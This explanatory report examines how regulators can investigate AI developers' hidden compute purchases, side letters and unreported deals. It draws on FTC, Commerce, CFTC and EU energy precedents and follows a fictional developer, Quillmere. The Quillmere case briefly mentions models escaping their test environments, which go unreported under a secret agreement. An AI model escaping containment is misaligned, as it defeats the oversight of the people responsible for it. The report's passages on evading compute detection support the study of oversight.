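# Regulators' investigative powers over AI developers' compute purchases and safety-relevant deals

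## What developers could hide, and how regulators investigate

Investigative powers legally allow a public authority to get information that a company has not volunteered. Competition authorities, securities regulators, bank supervisors and workplace inspectors have long held such powers, which let them require regular reports, demand documents, question people under oath and, in some sectors, enter buildings. Developers of advanced AI models now face these powers too, partly from existing agencies and partly from new AI laws. Outsiders cannot easily see how much computing power a developer has or how it is used, which affects how capable the developer's next model will be. They also rarely see what it has promised its investors, suppliers and competitors, although a contract can determine how long safety testing lasts or who gets a model first.

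### How a developer gets compute

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers buy or rent to train and run AI models. Advanced models run in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the upfront cost leads many developers to rent from "compute providers", chiefly large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

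A developer can also buy chips and install them in its own building, lease a data centre, or lease the chips inside one. It can go through a reseller, which buys hardware or capacity and sells it on, and the original seller's books may then show only the reseller's name. It can also receive capacity as part of an investment.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used most of these routes in 2026 and disclosed many of them in its filing for a public share offering. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business through April 2036 and pay the difference if it uses less, according to Mint's *Explained*. Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to provide up to $15 billion in financing, which it releases in stages as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported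 deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX, and $125.2 billion in rent under five-year leases for compute that partners will house and manage. Forkast described special-purpose companies that buy Google's AI chips with borrowed money and lease them to Anthropic.

The buyer named on a chip invoice may be a legitimate financing company, and a regulator that treated every unfamiliar buyer as suspicious would mostly find ordinary lending. Even a full list of purchases would not show how the chips were used. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* noted that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. A regulator would need usage records as well as invoices to work out how much of the purchased compute went to training.

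### Deals that affect safety

A safety-relevant deal is a contract or understanding that affects how safely a company develops AI. Compute supply contracts count because their terms can put pressure on developers. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, about 80% of the spending Anthropic planned in an earlier, confidential version of its filing was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, while capacity from Elon Musk's xAI was largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. A developer may feel pressure to release products sooner if it owes the money either way, and to heed its supplier's wishes if it could lose capacity in three months.

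Investments paid in compute can carry more direct influence. Some give the investor board seats or a right to be consulted, and some require the developer to spend much of the money on the investor's own cloud, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. But investment does not always bring influence. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no board seat.

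Model-access and licensing deals set who may use, host or adapt a model, and on what conditions. A deal could give a favoured customer a version with weaker safeguards, or access before testing ends. Agreements with outside evaluators set what the evaluators can see and whether the developer can delay or edit what they publish, so the value of their access depends heavily on the contract. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops.

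Rivals may also agree on the pace of development or on what they disclose. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, defines pacing agreements as coordinated commitments to slow capability development until safety research catches up, and warns that US antitrust law may treat them as agreements between competitors to restrict output. Subscribers to AI chatbots have already sued four companies on that theory. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own.

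Whether a deal is lawful is a separate question from whether it is good for safety. An agreement among developers to slow down might reduce risk and still break competition law, while a clause that lets an investor hurry a release might be legal. Most of the deals described here are lawful, and many are public because the companies announced them, as Anthropic did with its expanded supply of chips from Google and Broadcom. Confidentiality is not in itself proof of wrongdoing, since companies keep contracts private to protect prices, trade secrets and the security of their sites.

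### An invented case

Quillmere is a fictional AI developer whose case later sections return to. The law where it operates requires developers to report serious safety incidents and every training run above a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Quillmere files its reports on time but conceals three things.

Quillmere has carried out a second large training run without reporting it. Several affiliates bought chips for the run in their own names, and a reseller abroad rented more computing capacity on Quillmere's behalf, so no single purchase looks big enough to matter.

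Quillmere has a side letter with its largest investor. A side letter is a separate document that changes or adds to a main contract, and outsiders often never see it. The main contract, which Quillmere has shown to the regulator, promises twelve weeks of safety testing before any release, but the side letter lets the investor cut that to three.

It also has an unwritten agreement with a rival. Over dinner, the two chief executives decided that neither company would report incidents in which a model escaped its test environment but did no damage outside the company.

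The hidden run plainly breaks the reporting duty. The side letter may break no rule unless the law requires developers to disclose testing terms, or unless Quillmere told the regulator that the twelve weeks were fixed, in which case the false statement is the more likely offence. By following the understanding, each company breaches its own duty to report incidents. Competition law might also cover the understanding, but it is less certain how it would treat an agreement to stay silent rather than one on price or output.

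The evidence also differs in each case. Records of the compute exist, but other companies abroad hold many of them. Both parties to the side letter have it on file, and neither wants to disclose it. The dinner left little evidence beyond two people's memories, a calendar entry, and perhaps a later message to a colleague.

### Why disclosure needs checking

Quillmere already has a duty to disclose, but the duty has not worked. Heim and colleagues argue more generally that oversight of advanced AI often relies on companies' self-reports, that incentives to obscure the results are growing, and that regulators struggle to detect violations without spot checks and ways to gather evidence.

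Even an honest and very detailed disclosure leaves gaps that a reader cannot fill. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard statement for a share offering that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the filing's table of contractual obligations stayed blank until an amendment on November 2, which put the total at $895.4 billion, and that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments. Readers know about the extra sum only because Anthropic chose to mention it, or because its lawyers or the securities regulator pressed for it.

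The closest case to Quillmere's side letter and its dinner is a drug case from 2006. Bristol-Myers Squibb (BMS) sold the blood thinner Plavix and wanted to settle a patent dispute with Apotex, which made a generic version. A 2003 statute required both companies to file the settlement with the FTC and the Department of Justice, along with a written description of any unwritten terms. An earlier FTC order also restricted BMS from making such settlements. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2009) describes the sequence of events.

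- In March 2006 BMS filed a settlement in which it promised not to launch its own generic Plavix for the first six months of Apotex's licence. FTC staff objected.
- On May 12 a BMS executive gave Apotex spoken assurances to the same effect. On May 30 BMS filed a revised settlement without the promise.
- On June 5 Apotex filed its copy, with a cover letter mentioning that BMS had made oral representations beyond the text.
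- On June 8 FTC staff asked BMS to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it had made no such promise. BMS certified this four days later. Apotex then filed a declaration to the contrary.
- On July 20 the FTC opened an investigation to find out which sworn statement was true. The Department of Justice opened a criminal one on July 28.

BMS pleaded guilty in 2007 to two counts of making false statements and paid $1 million, the statutory maximum (Department of Justice, *Bristol-Myers Squibb Pleads Guilty to Lying to the Federal Government*, 2007). A former senior executive later pleaded guilty too (Department of Justice, *Former Bristol-Myers Squibb Senior Executive Pleads Guilty for Role in Dishonest Dealings*). In 2009 the company paid a civil penalty of $2.1 million, and the FTC warned that companies cannot reach oral understandings and "simply omit them" from required filings. The two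 payments together were less than 0.1% of US Plavix sales in 2006, which exceeded $3.5 billion.

The disclosure duty helped here, but conditions were favourable. Both parties had to file separately, and Apotex had no wish to hide the promise. FTC staff also knew which term to ask about because they had already rejected it. If Apotex had kept quiet, the FTC would have held a contract that looked acceptable and a sworn certificate that nothing was missing. In Quillmere's case, the investor and the rival both benefit from silence, and the regulator has seen no earlier draft. The certificate could not supply evidence of an omission, but it was still useful because it made the omission a provable lie once other evidence arrived.

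### Supervision, market studies, civil and criminal investigations

An agency can question a company in several capacities, and the company's rights depend on which one the agency is acting in. The table shows the usual pattern, mainly for the United States.

| Kind of inquiry | What starts it | Typical tools | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supervision | The company falls under the law; nobody need suspect anything | Regular reports, and examiners' visits in some sectors | Corrections, or a referral to investigators |
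| Market study | The agency wants to understand a business practice | Orders to file special reports | Usually a public report |
| Civil investigation | The agency suspects a breach of a particular law | Demands for documents, written answers and testimony | Closure, settlement, or a case that can end in orders and penalties |
| Criminal investigation | Prosecutors suspect a crime | Grand jury subpoenas, and search warrants from a judge | Closure, or charges that can end in fines and prison |

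The FTC conducts market studies under Section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it order a company to file a special report. The FTC (2025) describes these as wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and in its market study of AI partnerships it took no view on whether anyone had broken the law. A study could show a regulator that side letters are common in AI investments, but it would be a poor way to prove what is in Quillmere's.

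The FTC would open a civil investigation for that, as it has done with OpenAI and Anthropic. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported the inquiry in September 2026 in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*; METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These were civil investigative demands (CIDs), though press reports called them subpoenas. A CID is a compulsory demand for evidence that a US agency can issue before it files any case. It is the only kind of compulsory demand that the FTC's consumer protection staff may use when they investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

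The FTC cannot bring criminal charges, but it can pass confidential material to prosecutors, subject to conditions, and civil and criminal investigations can run at the same time. In the Plavix matter, the FTC served a CID on BMS, as FDAnews' *FTC Launches New Civil Probe in Plavix Deal* reported, while the criminal inquiry was still open. Criminal cases carry the strongest protections, including proof beyond reasonable doubt and the right against self-incrimination. A Quillmere executive who talks freely to a friendly supervisor may be giving a prosecutor evidence, so a careful lawyer will ask at the first meeting what kind of inquiry this is.

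### From lead to finding

An investigation needs a lead, which may come from an insider, a competitor, or a mismatch between two companies' records. Comparing records is quite promising for compute. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced several of Anthropic's contracts through other companies' filings before Anthropic's own filings became public, including a SpaceX agreement at $1.25 billion a month and a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. But this method can miss deals. A deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's securities filings, and Quillmere's foreign reseller may file nothing public.

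Next, the FTC's commissioners pass a resolution that permits compulsory process, meaning legal demands that the recipient must obey or challenge. For a civil investigative demand (CID), the U.S. Code (2011) requires only "reason to believe" that a person may have relevant material or information. The agency could therefore send a CID to Quillmere's reseller, if the reseller is within its jurisdiction, without suspecting the reseller of anything. The same provision requires the demand to state the suspected conduct and the law that applies, so the recipient learns what the agency is investigating.

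For that reason, investigators try to secure evidence early. They usually write to the company telling it to suspend routine deletion of emails, chat messages and logs. Anyone who destroys material after that risks an obstruction charge. For the hidden training run, a similar letter to the compute providers may matter more, because Quillmere cannot delete a provider's copy of the records. Heim and colleagues note that providers hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware.

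Investigators normally send written demands before taking testimony, because they question people better with the documents in hand. A CID can require existing documents, physical objects and written answers, and the recipient can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel it. In Quillmere's case, the regulator should ask for every agreement with the investor, written or oral, since a request for "the investment contract" would produce only the main contract. In the 2026 inquiry, the FTC asked for documents first and planned to question top executives and approach other companies later, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

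Testimony is probably the only way to learn what happened at the dinner. Investigators would question the two executives separately and compare their answers with the calendar entry and with the incidents that each company failed to report. Inspections, where the law allows them, are better suited to investigating the compute. Inspectors can count chips and read the logs of what ran on them, but a visit to Quillmere's own building would miss whatever the reseller rented abroad. These steps have no fixed order. FTC staff, for example, obtained the false certificate from BMS more than five weeks before the agency opened a formal investigation.

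At the end of an investigation, the FTC can issue a complaint if it has "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. A complaint is only an accusation. If the company contests it within the agency, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, the commissioners can review the decision, and the company can then go to a federal appeals court. The Plavix matter ran from a cover letter in June 2006 to a civil penalty in March 2009, even with a guilty plea. Quillmere could release several models in that time. The FTC can ask a court to halt conduct that it believes is breaking the law, or is about to, while its own proceeding continues, but it needs enough evidence to persuade a judge at that early stage.

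## Standing reports and records of compute purchases

The FTC needs a lead before it investigates, and it may wait a long time for one. Standing reports, which companies must file at regular intervals whether or not anyone suspects them, can produce leads without anyone coming forward. Of the three things Quillmere conceals, these reports are most likely to expose the second training run, because the run needed chips, buildings and electricity, and its suppliers kept records.

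### From chip sale to training run

| Step | Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Order, invoice, serial numbers | Chipmaker, server builder, reseller | Number and model of chips, price, named buyer | Who controls the buyer |
| Delivery | Shipping and customs papers | Carrier, customs authority | Date, destination, declared contents | Whether the chips stayed there |
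| Financing | Lease or loan agreement | Lender, leasing company | Who pays, and who may use the chips | How heavily anyone uses them |
| Building | Property lease, power contract, meter readings | Landlord, electricity supplier | Size of the site and the power it draws | Which chips are inside, and whose work they do |
| Cloud rental | Contract and bills | Compute provider | Hardware rented, and for how many hours | The real customer behind a reseller |
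| Training run | Logs from chips and networks | Whoever operates the machines | How hard the chips worked, and which ones worked together | The model's purpose and training data |

Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter a provider's billing data, such as the number of machines and hours. Customers can more easily fake what they tell the provider about themselves, including names, addresses and payment details. So a provider may know exactly how much compute it rented out and still be wrong about who rented it.

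Electricity records give a rough ceiling on the number of chips at a site. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, Anthropic's 401-megawatt lease in Kentucky could support about 270,000 chips. The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their power and energy use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports as well as power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

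### How many chips make 10^26 operations

An investigator can use a chip count to estimate the largest training run the chips allow. The estimate depends on the chips' peak speed and on utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve in practice.

Chip-hours = operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second running at 40% utilisation. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish in about 29 days, and a cluster of 25,000 in about 116 days.

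That speed is close to the published figure for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. For the newer B200, Nvidia publishes about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. At that rate, the same run takes about 31 million chip-hours, or 13 days on 100,000 chips. Rental prices vary with the size and length of the contract, but at $3 to $6 an hour per B200, the run would cost $93 million to $185 million.

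These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Chip data sheets often list a higher speed that relies on "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations and that ordinary training rarely uses. Training in an 8-bit format roughly doubles the B200's peak speed again. The utilisation figure is also a guess unless someone has measured it. Heim and colleagues estimated that a 10^26-operation run would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. By the formula above, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, so about 38,000 would be enough.

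The threshold is also small compared with what the largest developers now buy. Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX would pay for more than six such runs every month, even at $6 per B200-hour. A regulator could not find one unreported run of that size in Anthropic's purchase totals. Purchase records are more useful against a company like Quillmere, whose hidden chips make up a large share of its total.

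### Adding up Quillmere's purchases

Suppose the law required chip sellers to report their deliveries and Quillmere to report every chip it controls. Quillmere reports 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. The sellers also report delivering 30,000 chips to Quillmere, so a regulator who matches the reports by company name finds no discrepancy.

The sellers' reports also list 9,000, 8,000 and 7,000 chips for three little-known companies. At 40% utilisation, even the largest would need about 320 days to reach 10^26 operations, so none of them stands out. But if the regulator learns that Quillmere controls all three buyers, the sellers' reports show 54,000 chips for the group, while Quillmere reported only 30,000. The 24,000 chips that Quillmere left out could reach the threshold in about 121 days.

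Quillmere also rented 16,000 chips through the reseller abroad. These chips bring the hidden total to 40,000 and cut the time to 72 days. The regulator will learn of them only if the reseller has to name its final customer.

Linking the affiliates is the hard part. Investigators can look for shared directors, a common delivery address, or one bank account that paid every invoice. A register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, would make this much easier. But the United States has moved away from such reporting. American Banker's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* reported a final rule that permanently exempts domestic companies from reporting their owners. An AI law could instead make each developer list its affiliates and count their chips as its own. Quillmere could still lie, but it would have to do so in writing, as Bristol-Myers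 Squibb did with its false certificate.

Matching also produces false alarms. A chipmaker, a server builder, a reseller and a leasing company may each record a sale of the same chip, and a regulator that added up every sale would count it four times. Serial numbers would prevent most of this double counting. Chips can also sit in a warehouse for months while a data centre waits for power. The missing 24,000 chips are a good reason to question Quillmere, but they do not prove that it trained anything.

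### What the chips were doing

Heim and colleagues call the total of chips and hours a "compute budget". It is only an upper limit on the size of any single training run, because the developer could have divided it among many small runs or used part of it to serve customers.

Usage logs help identify large training runs. Heim and colleagues expected such a run to use tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate and exchanging data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. Six compute providers told them in interviews that providers often already collect this kind of information to improve their services.

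The evidence that software can reliably recognise training is more limited. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier used data on how the chips behaved to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5% error rate might be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer. A developer can change its workload to avoid detection, though this usually makes the run slower and more expensive. Since 2024, developers have also come to use much more compute for training in which models generate answers and learn from the graded results. This kind of training can look more like serving customers.

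In Quillmere's case, logs showing that 40,000 chips worked together for ten weeks would be strong evidence, because Quillmere could hardly explain that as a set of unrelated small experiments. But its affiliates operate 24,000 of those chips and could delete or edit the logs.

### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The United States came close to requiring standing reports on compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most capable models and from owners of large computing clusters. Commerce gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls. BIS sent a mandatory survey to selected companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

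The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for "national defense". Congress has since widened that term to include energy, critical infrastructure and homeland security. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", according to the notice of the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It also covers regular reports, record-keeping, inspection of books and premises, and sworn testimony, and few agencies have all of these powers in one provision.

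A US company would have had to report to BIS if it carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to start one within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough internal connections. Reports would have been due by email every quarter. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model, safety test results and anything else relevant to national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer these, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that stopped meeting these criteria would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

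The six-month forecast was important because a training run can take less than a quarter. With 100,000 H100-class chips, a developer could start and finish a 10^26-operation run between two reporting dates.

The cluster test would have missed Quillmere. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second is exactly at the threshold, and Quillmere's 40,000 hidden chips reach only 40% of it, even if they were all in one building. The training-run test would have covered Quillmere, assuming it is a US company, but only if Quillmere reported itself. Heim and colleagues noted that the executive order did not specify how anyone would verify what developers reported.

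BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. The leading developers did not object in principle. According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security. Others were more critical, including Omaar (2024), who objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* to using computing thresholds at all.

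The main legal objection was that the government was using an emergency defence law for peacetime regulation, as the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued in its comment on the proposal. Commerce had mostly used Section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of the AI industry in 1994, and never for open-ended quarterly reports. Bullock considered the objection weak because nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion and presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes well outside arms production. The Act's text seems to favour Bullock, but no court has ruled on the question.

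President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposed rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not finalised in November 2024, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since. The revocation did not change Section 705 itself, which Commerce can use under a separate, older order. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* notes that Congress last renewed the Act in 2019, through September 2025. Any new demand under Section 705 would need a later extension.

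### Customer identification for cloud companies

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing capacity. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when they knew that a deal could let a foreign person train a large AI model capable of assisting cyberattacks. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that attackers can hide behind foreign resellers that do not track their customers' identities, so investigators cannot identify the attackers through a legal demand.

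Some commenters argued that skilled attackers would evade the identity checks, and most thought the checks would burden cloud companies. BIS acknowledged the costs, offered standards that took account of a provider's size and risk, and proposed exempting companies with good security programmes. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would make the rule cheaper but remove most of its value against a dishonest customer such as Quillmere, which would certify that it was training nothing large.

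The privacy objections are harder to dismiss. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, argued that the rule would force providers to hand over subscriber details that the Stored Communications Act bars them from disclosing without a subpoena or other legal process. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* also pointed out that providers would have to ask their American users for documents just to show that they were not foreign. Checking only the few customers who rent enough compute to train an advanced model would reduce both problems.

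This rule is also still a proposal, as far as public records show. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as not enacted in March 2025. Its duty to report AI training lost its legal basis when Biden's order was revoked. The identity checks still have theirs, because they rest on an order Trump signed in January 2021. Even in full force, the rule would not have required a reseller to report Quillmere if Quillmere were American, because it covered only foreign customers.

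Commerce has since required some reports from sellers. A November 2026 rule aimed mainly at Chinese access to chips requires suppliers to send BIS monthly reports with product details if they use an exemption for US-headquartered recipients in five countries, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS could compare these reports with other sales records, although the reports exclude deliveries inside the United States.

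### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues went further than either proposal. They suggested that compute providers secure the systems they host, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers report, and in some cases cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

Under this scheme, a customer that wants enough hardware to train an advanced model must first prove its identity and declare its plans. The provider then compares the declaration with its own usage data. If a customer says it is training several small models but the data look like one large run, the provider asks for an explanation and can refer the case to the regulator. The scheme would also cover domestic customers, so if Quillmere were a domestic company, it would have to declare its rented capacity.

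Privacy is the most obvious concern. Heim and colleagues reply that providers would need only their own billing and technical data, and would not read a customer's code or training data. Providers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is a good answer for ordinary cloud users, who would fall outside the scheme, but it is less reassuring for AI developers, because some of the largest providers also build competing models and could learn a lot from a rival's training schedule. Any such scheme would need to strictly limit who inside the provider sees the data.

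They argue that the burden on customers would be limited, because few rent compute at this scale and those who do can afford the checks. The cost to smaller providers is a more serious problem, and they accept that new duties could strengthen the position of the largest cloud companies. They also accept that customers might move to countries with weaker rules, so they recommend international standards.

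A developer could also split a run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult for the most advanced models. If a new model needs ten times the threshold, the developer would have to find more than ten large providers to keep each share below it. But a run only slightly over the threshold could be split between two providers. To detect this, providers would need to compare records or send them to a regulator that could. The scheme also works badly when the developer owns the data centre, because it would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections for those cases.

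### Large-trader reports in commodity markets

US commodity regulators have dealt for decades with a problem like the one Quillmere's affiliates pose. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell goods such as corn or oil at a set price on a later date. A trader who secretly builds a very large position can distort the price, and can hide the position by spreading it across several brokers and companies.

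The CFTC therefore collects the data mainly from brokers. Its regulations require brokers and clearing members to report each day every customer whose position reaches a set level, such as 250 contracts for corn. Once a customer reaches the level in one delivery month, the broker must report that customer's positions in all months for the commodity. The broker also files a form that identifies who owns and controls the account. The CFTC can then require the trader to file a separate form on its business and its ownership links to other traders.

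CFTC staff use these forms to combine related accounts. The CFTC's rules on position limits generally treat an ownership stake of 10% or more as a link, with some exemptions. The agency says the reports usually capture 70% to 90% of all open contracts in a market. Staff look for traders whose positions are large compared with the market or with the supply available for delivery, especially as a contract nears expiry.

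When the CFTC has questions about the daily data, it can issue a "special call", a demand for more detail that needs no subpoena. Traders with reportable positions must keep records of their related dealings, including trades in the physical goods, and hand them over on request. If someone ignores certain special calls, the CFTC can stop them from trading except to close existing positions. A compute regulator could use a similar tool to ask Quillmere's affiliates how they were using their chips, without first opening a formal investigation.

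In 2008 the CFTC used special calls to examine private deals that its daily reports did not cover. Its *Staff Report on Commodity Swap Dealers & Index Traders* (2008) identified 550 clients of the dealers the agency questioned. When staff added the clients' private positions to their exchange positions, 18 traders in 13 markets appeared to hold more than an exchange or federal limit would have allowed if all their positions had been on an exchange. This did not mean they had broken the law, because the limits did not apply to private deals, but the exchange reports alone would not have shown how large their positions were.

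The system has also failed when trading moved out of its reach. In 2006, the hedge fund Amaranth built enormous positions in natural gas. When its exchange ordered it to cut them that August, it moved them to an electronic market with no position limits or large-trader reports, as a US Senate subcommittee described in *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007). Congress extended the reporting rules to important contracts on such markets in 2008. Quillmere's use of a foreign reseller is much the same tactic, and a reporting system that covered only domestic chip sales would encourage it.

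### Energy transactions under REMIT

The EU collects far more data on its wholesale electricity and gas markets. The 2011 Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT) bans insider trading and market manipulation. To help enforce those bans, it requires companies to report their trades to the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER). Reporting began in October 2015 for standard contracts on organised markets and in April 2016 for most others.

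Each company first registers with a national regulator and receives a unique code. It then reports the product, price, quantity, time, parties and beneficiaries of each transaction. It also reports orders that never led to a trade, because a manipulator may place orders only to mislead others. Companies report standard contracts by the next working day and specially negotiated ones within a month. In a private deal, both sides report using a shared transaction number, so ACER can pair the two reports and find discrepancies.

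ACER also receives data on the capacity and use of power plants, gas storage and transmission lines. This is probably the most useful feature for compute, because a regulator can compare what a company sold with what its equipment was doing. In a similar system for compute, the cloud company and the developer would both report their contract under the same number, and the cloud company would also report the hours its chips ran. The regulator could then spot a contract for 16,000 chips that no developer had reported.

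ACER's software screens the data for suspicious patterns, and its analysts review the alerts before passing cases to national regulators, which investigate and impose penalties. Exchanges and brokers must also report suspicious trades. In 2020 the power company InterGen agreed to pay about £37 million after Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found that it had misled the grid operator in 2016 about how much electricity its plants would generate.

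The transaction database's contribution to such results is harder to tell, because exchanges, grid operators and rivals also notice strange behaviour. In 2018, for example, the French regulator fined the trading company Vitol €5 million for manipulating gas prices in 2013 and 2014, before EU-wide transaction reporting began. The database may mostly help investigators confirm suspicions and reconstruct events quickly, which would still be valuable.

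Until 2024, ACER could see trades across the whole EU but had to leave investigations to national regulators, who often saw only part of a cross-border scheme. A reform that took effect in May 2024 lets ACER investigate cross-border cases itself. ACER can demand information, take statements, inspect premises and impose repeated penalty payments on companies that refuse to cooperate. National regulators still decide on fines for market manipulation. The reform also requires traders based outside the EU to appoint a representative in a member state where they are active, so that regulators have someone to contact.

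The CFTC's approach would probably be the better starting point for compute. A handful of companies buy most of the chips that matter, so a regulator could learn a lot from monthly reports by the largest sellers and cloud companies, provided that it could group affiliates and ask follow-up questions. It could also adopt REMIT's unique company codes, reports from both parties and data on actual use. Reporting every small rental would be very costly and add little benefit. Neither system would uncover Quillmere's side letter, because the letter changes a testing period but not the amount of compute.

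## Written demands for contracts and transaction records

A regulator would usually get Quillmere's side letter, which lets the investor cut safety testing from twelve weeks to three, by issuing a written demand, which is an order to hand over records or answer questions by a set date. The demand's wording matters because the company's lawyers will probably hand over nothing that falls outside it.

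### The parts of a demand

The table breaks down the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024), the template for the orders the agency sent to AI developers and their cloud partners in January 2024.

| Part | In the FTC's 2024 order | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Section 6(b) and a resolution of the commissioners | Whether the company must obey, and how the agency may use the answers |
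| Subject | One named investment or partnership | Which deals count |
| Period | January 2017 to the date of the order; from January 2022 for some items | Whether early talks and late amendments count |
| Record-holders | For some items, the board, chief officers, and the most senior people in charge of areas such as pricing, security and product deployment | Whose files the company must search |
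| Definitions | "Company" includes affiliates with a stake of 25% or more; "agreement" has no definition | What the company can leave out without lying |
| Format | Emails with blind-copied names and sending times; spreadsheets with working formulas | Whether investigators can sort, match and date the records |
| Deadline | 45 days, with a call to FTC staff in the first 14 | How long the company has to search |
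| Preservation | No instruction | Whether routine deletion continues |
| Certification | A sworn report, and an officer's affidavit about the copies | Who answers for a false response |
| Privileged items | A log giving authors, recipients, dates and reasons | Whether the agency can contest a refusal |

The order covered less than the definition of "Company" suggests. A separate instruction told each recipient not to seek records from separately incorporated affiliates. The recipient had to provide such records only if it already had or controlled them. Otherwise it had 14 days to tell the FTC who had them. If Quillmere kept the side letter at an affiliate, the FTC would get a name and address and then have to send a second order.

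The affidavit was also limited because the officer swore that the copies were true and complete copies of the originals, but not that the company had produced every document the FTC asked for. For a civil investigative demand (CID), by contrast, the U.S. Code requires a sworn certificate that the company has produced all the demanded material in its possession or control.

The FTC was stricter about search methods. Large companies find documents with keywords and software, and a poor list of keywords can accidentally miss a letter. Before using such tools, each company had to describe them to FTC staff. It also had to supply its proposed search terms, the number of documents containing each term, a glossary of company acronyms, and random samples of the documents the search had left out. If Quillmere's staff always call the side letter "the Larch note", a search for "side letter" finds nothing,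 but FTC staff might still discover it through the glossary or the samples.

### A demand that would catch the side letter

If the regulator asks for "all agreements concerning the investment" and defines an agreement as a signed contract between Quillmere and the investor, Quillmere's lawyers could leave out the side letter. They could argue that it is not a contract with the investor, because a fund that the investor manages signed it, and that it does not concern the investment, because its single page deals with "release scheduling". An officer could then swear, more or less truthfully, that the response was complete. Bristol-Myers Squibb could not make this kind of argument over Plavix, because FTC staff had asked about the exact promise it had made.

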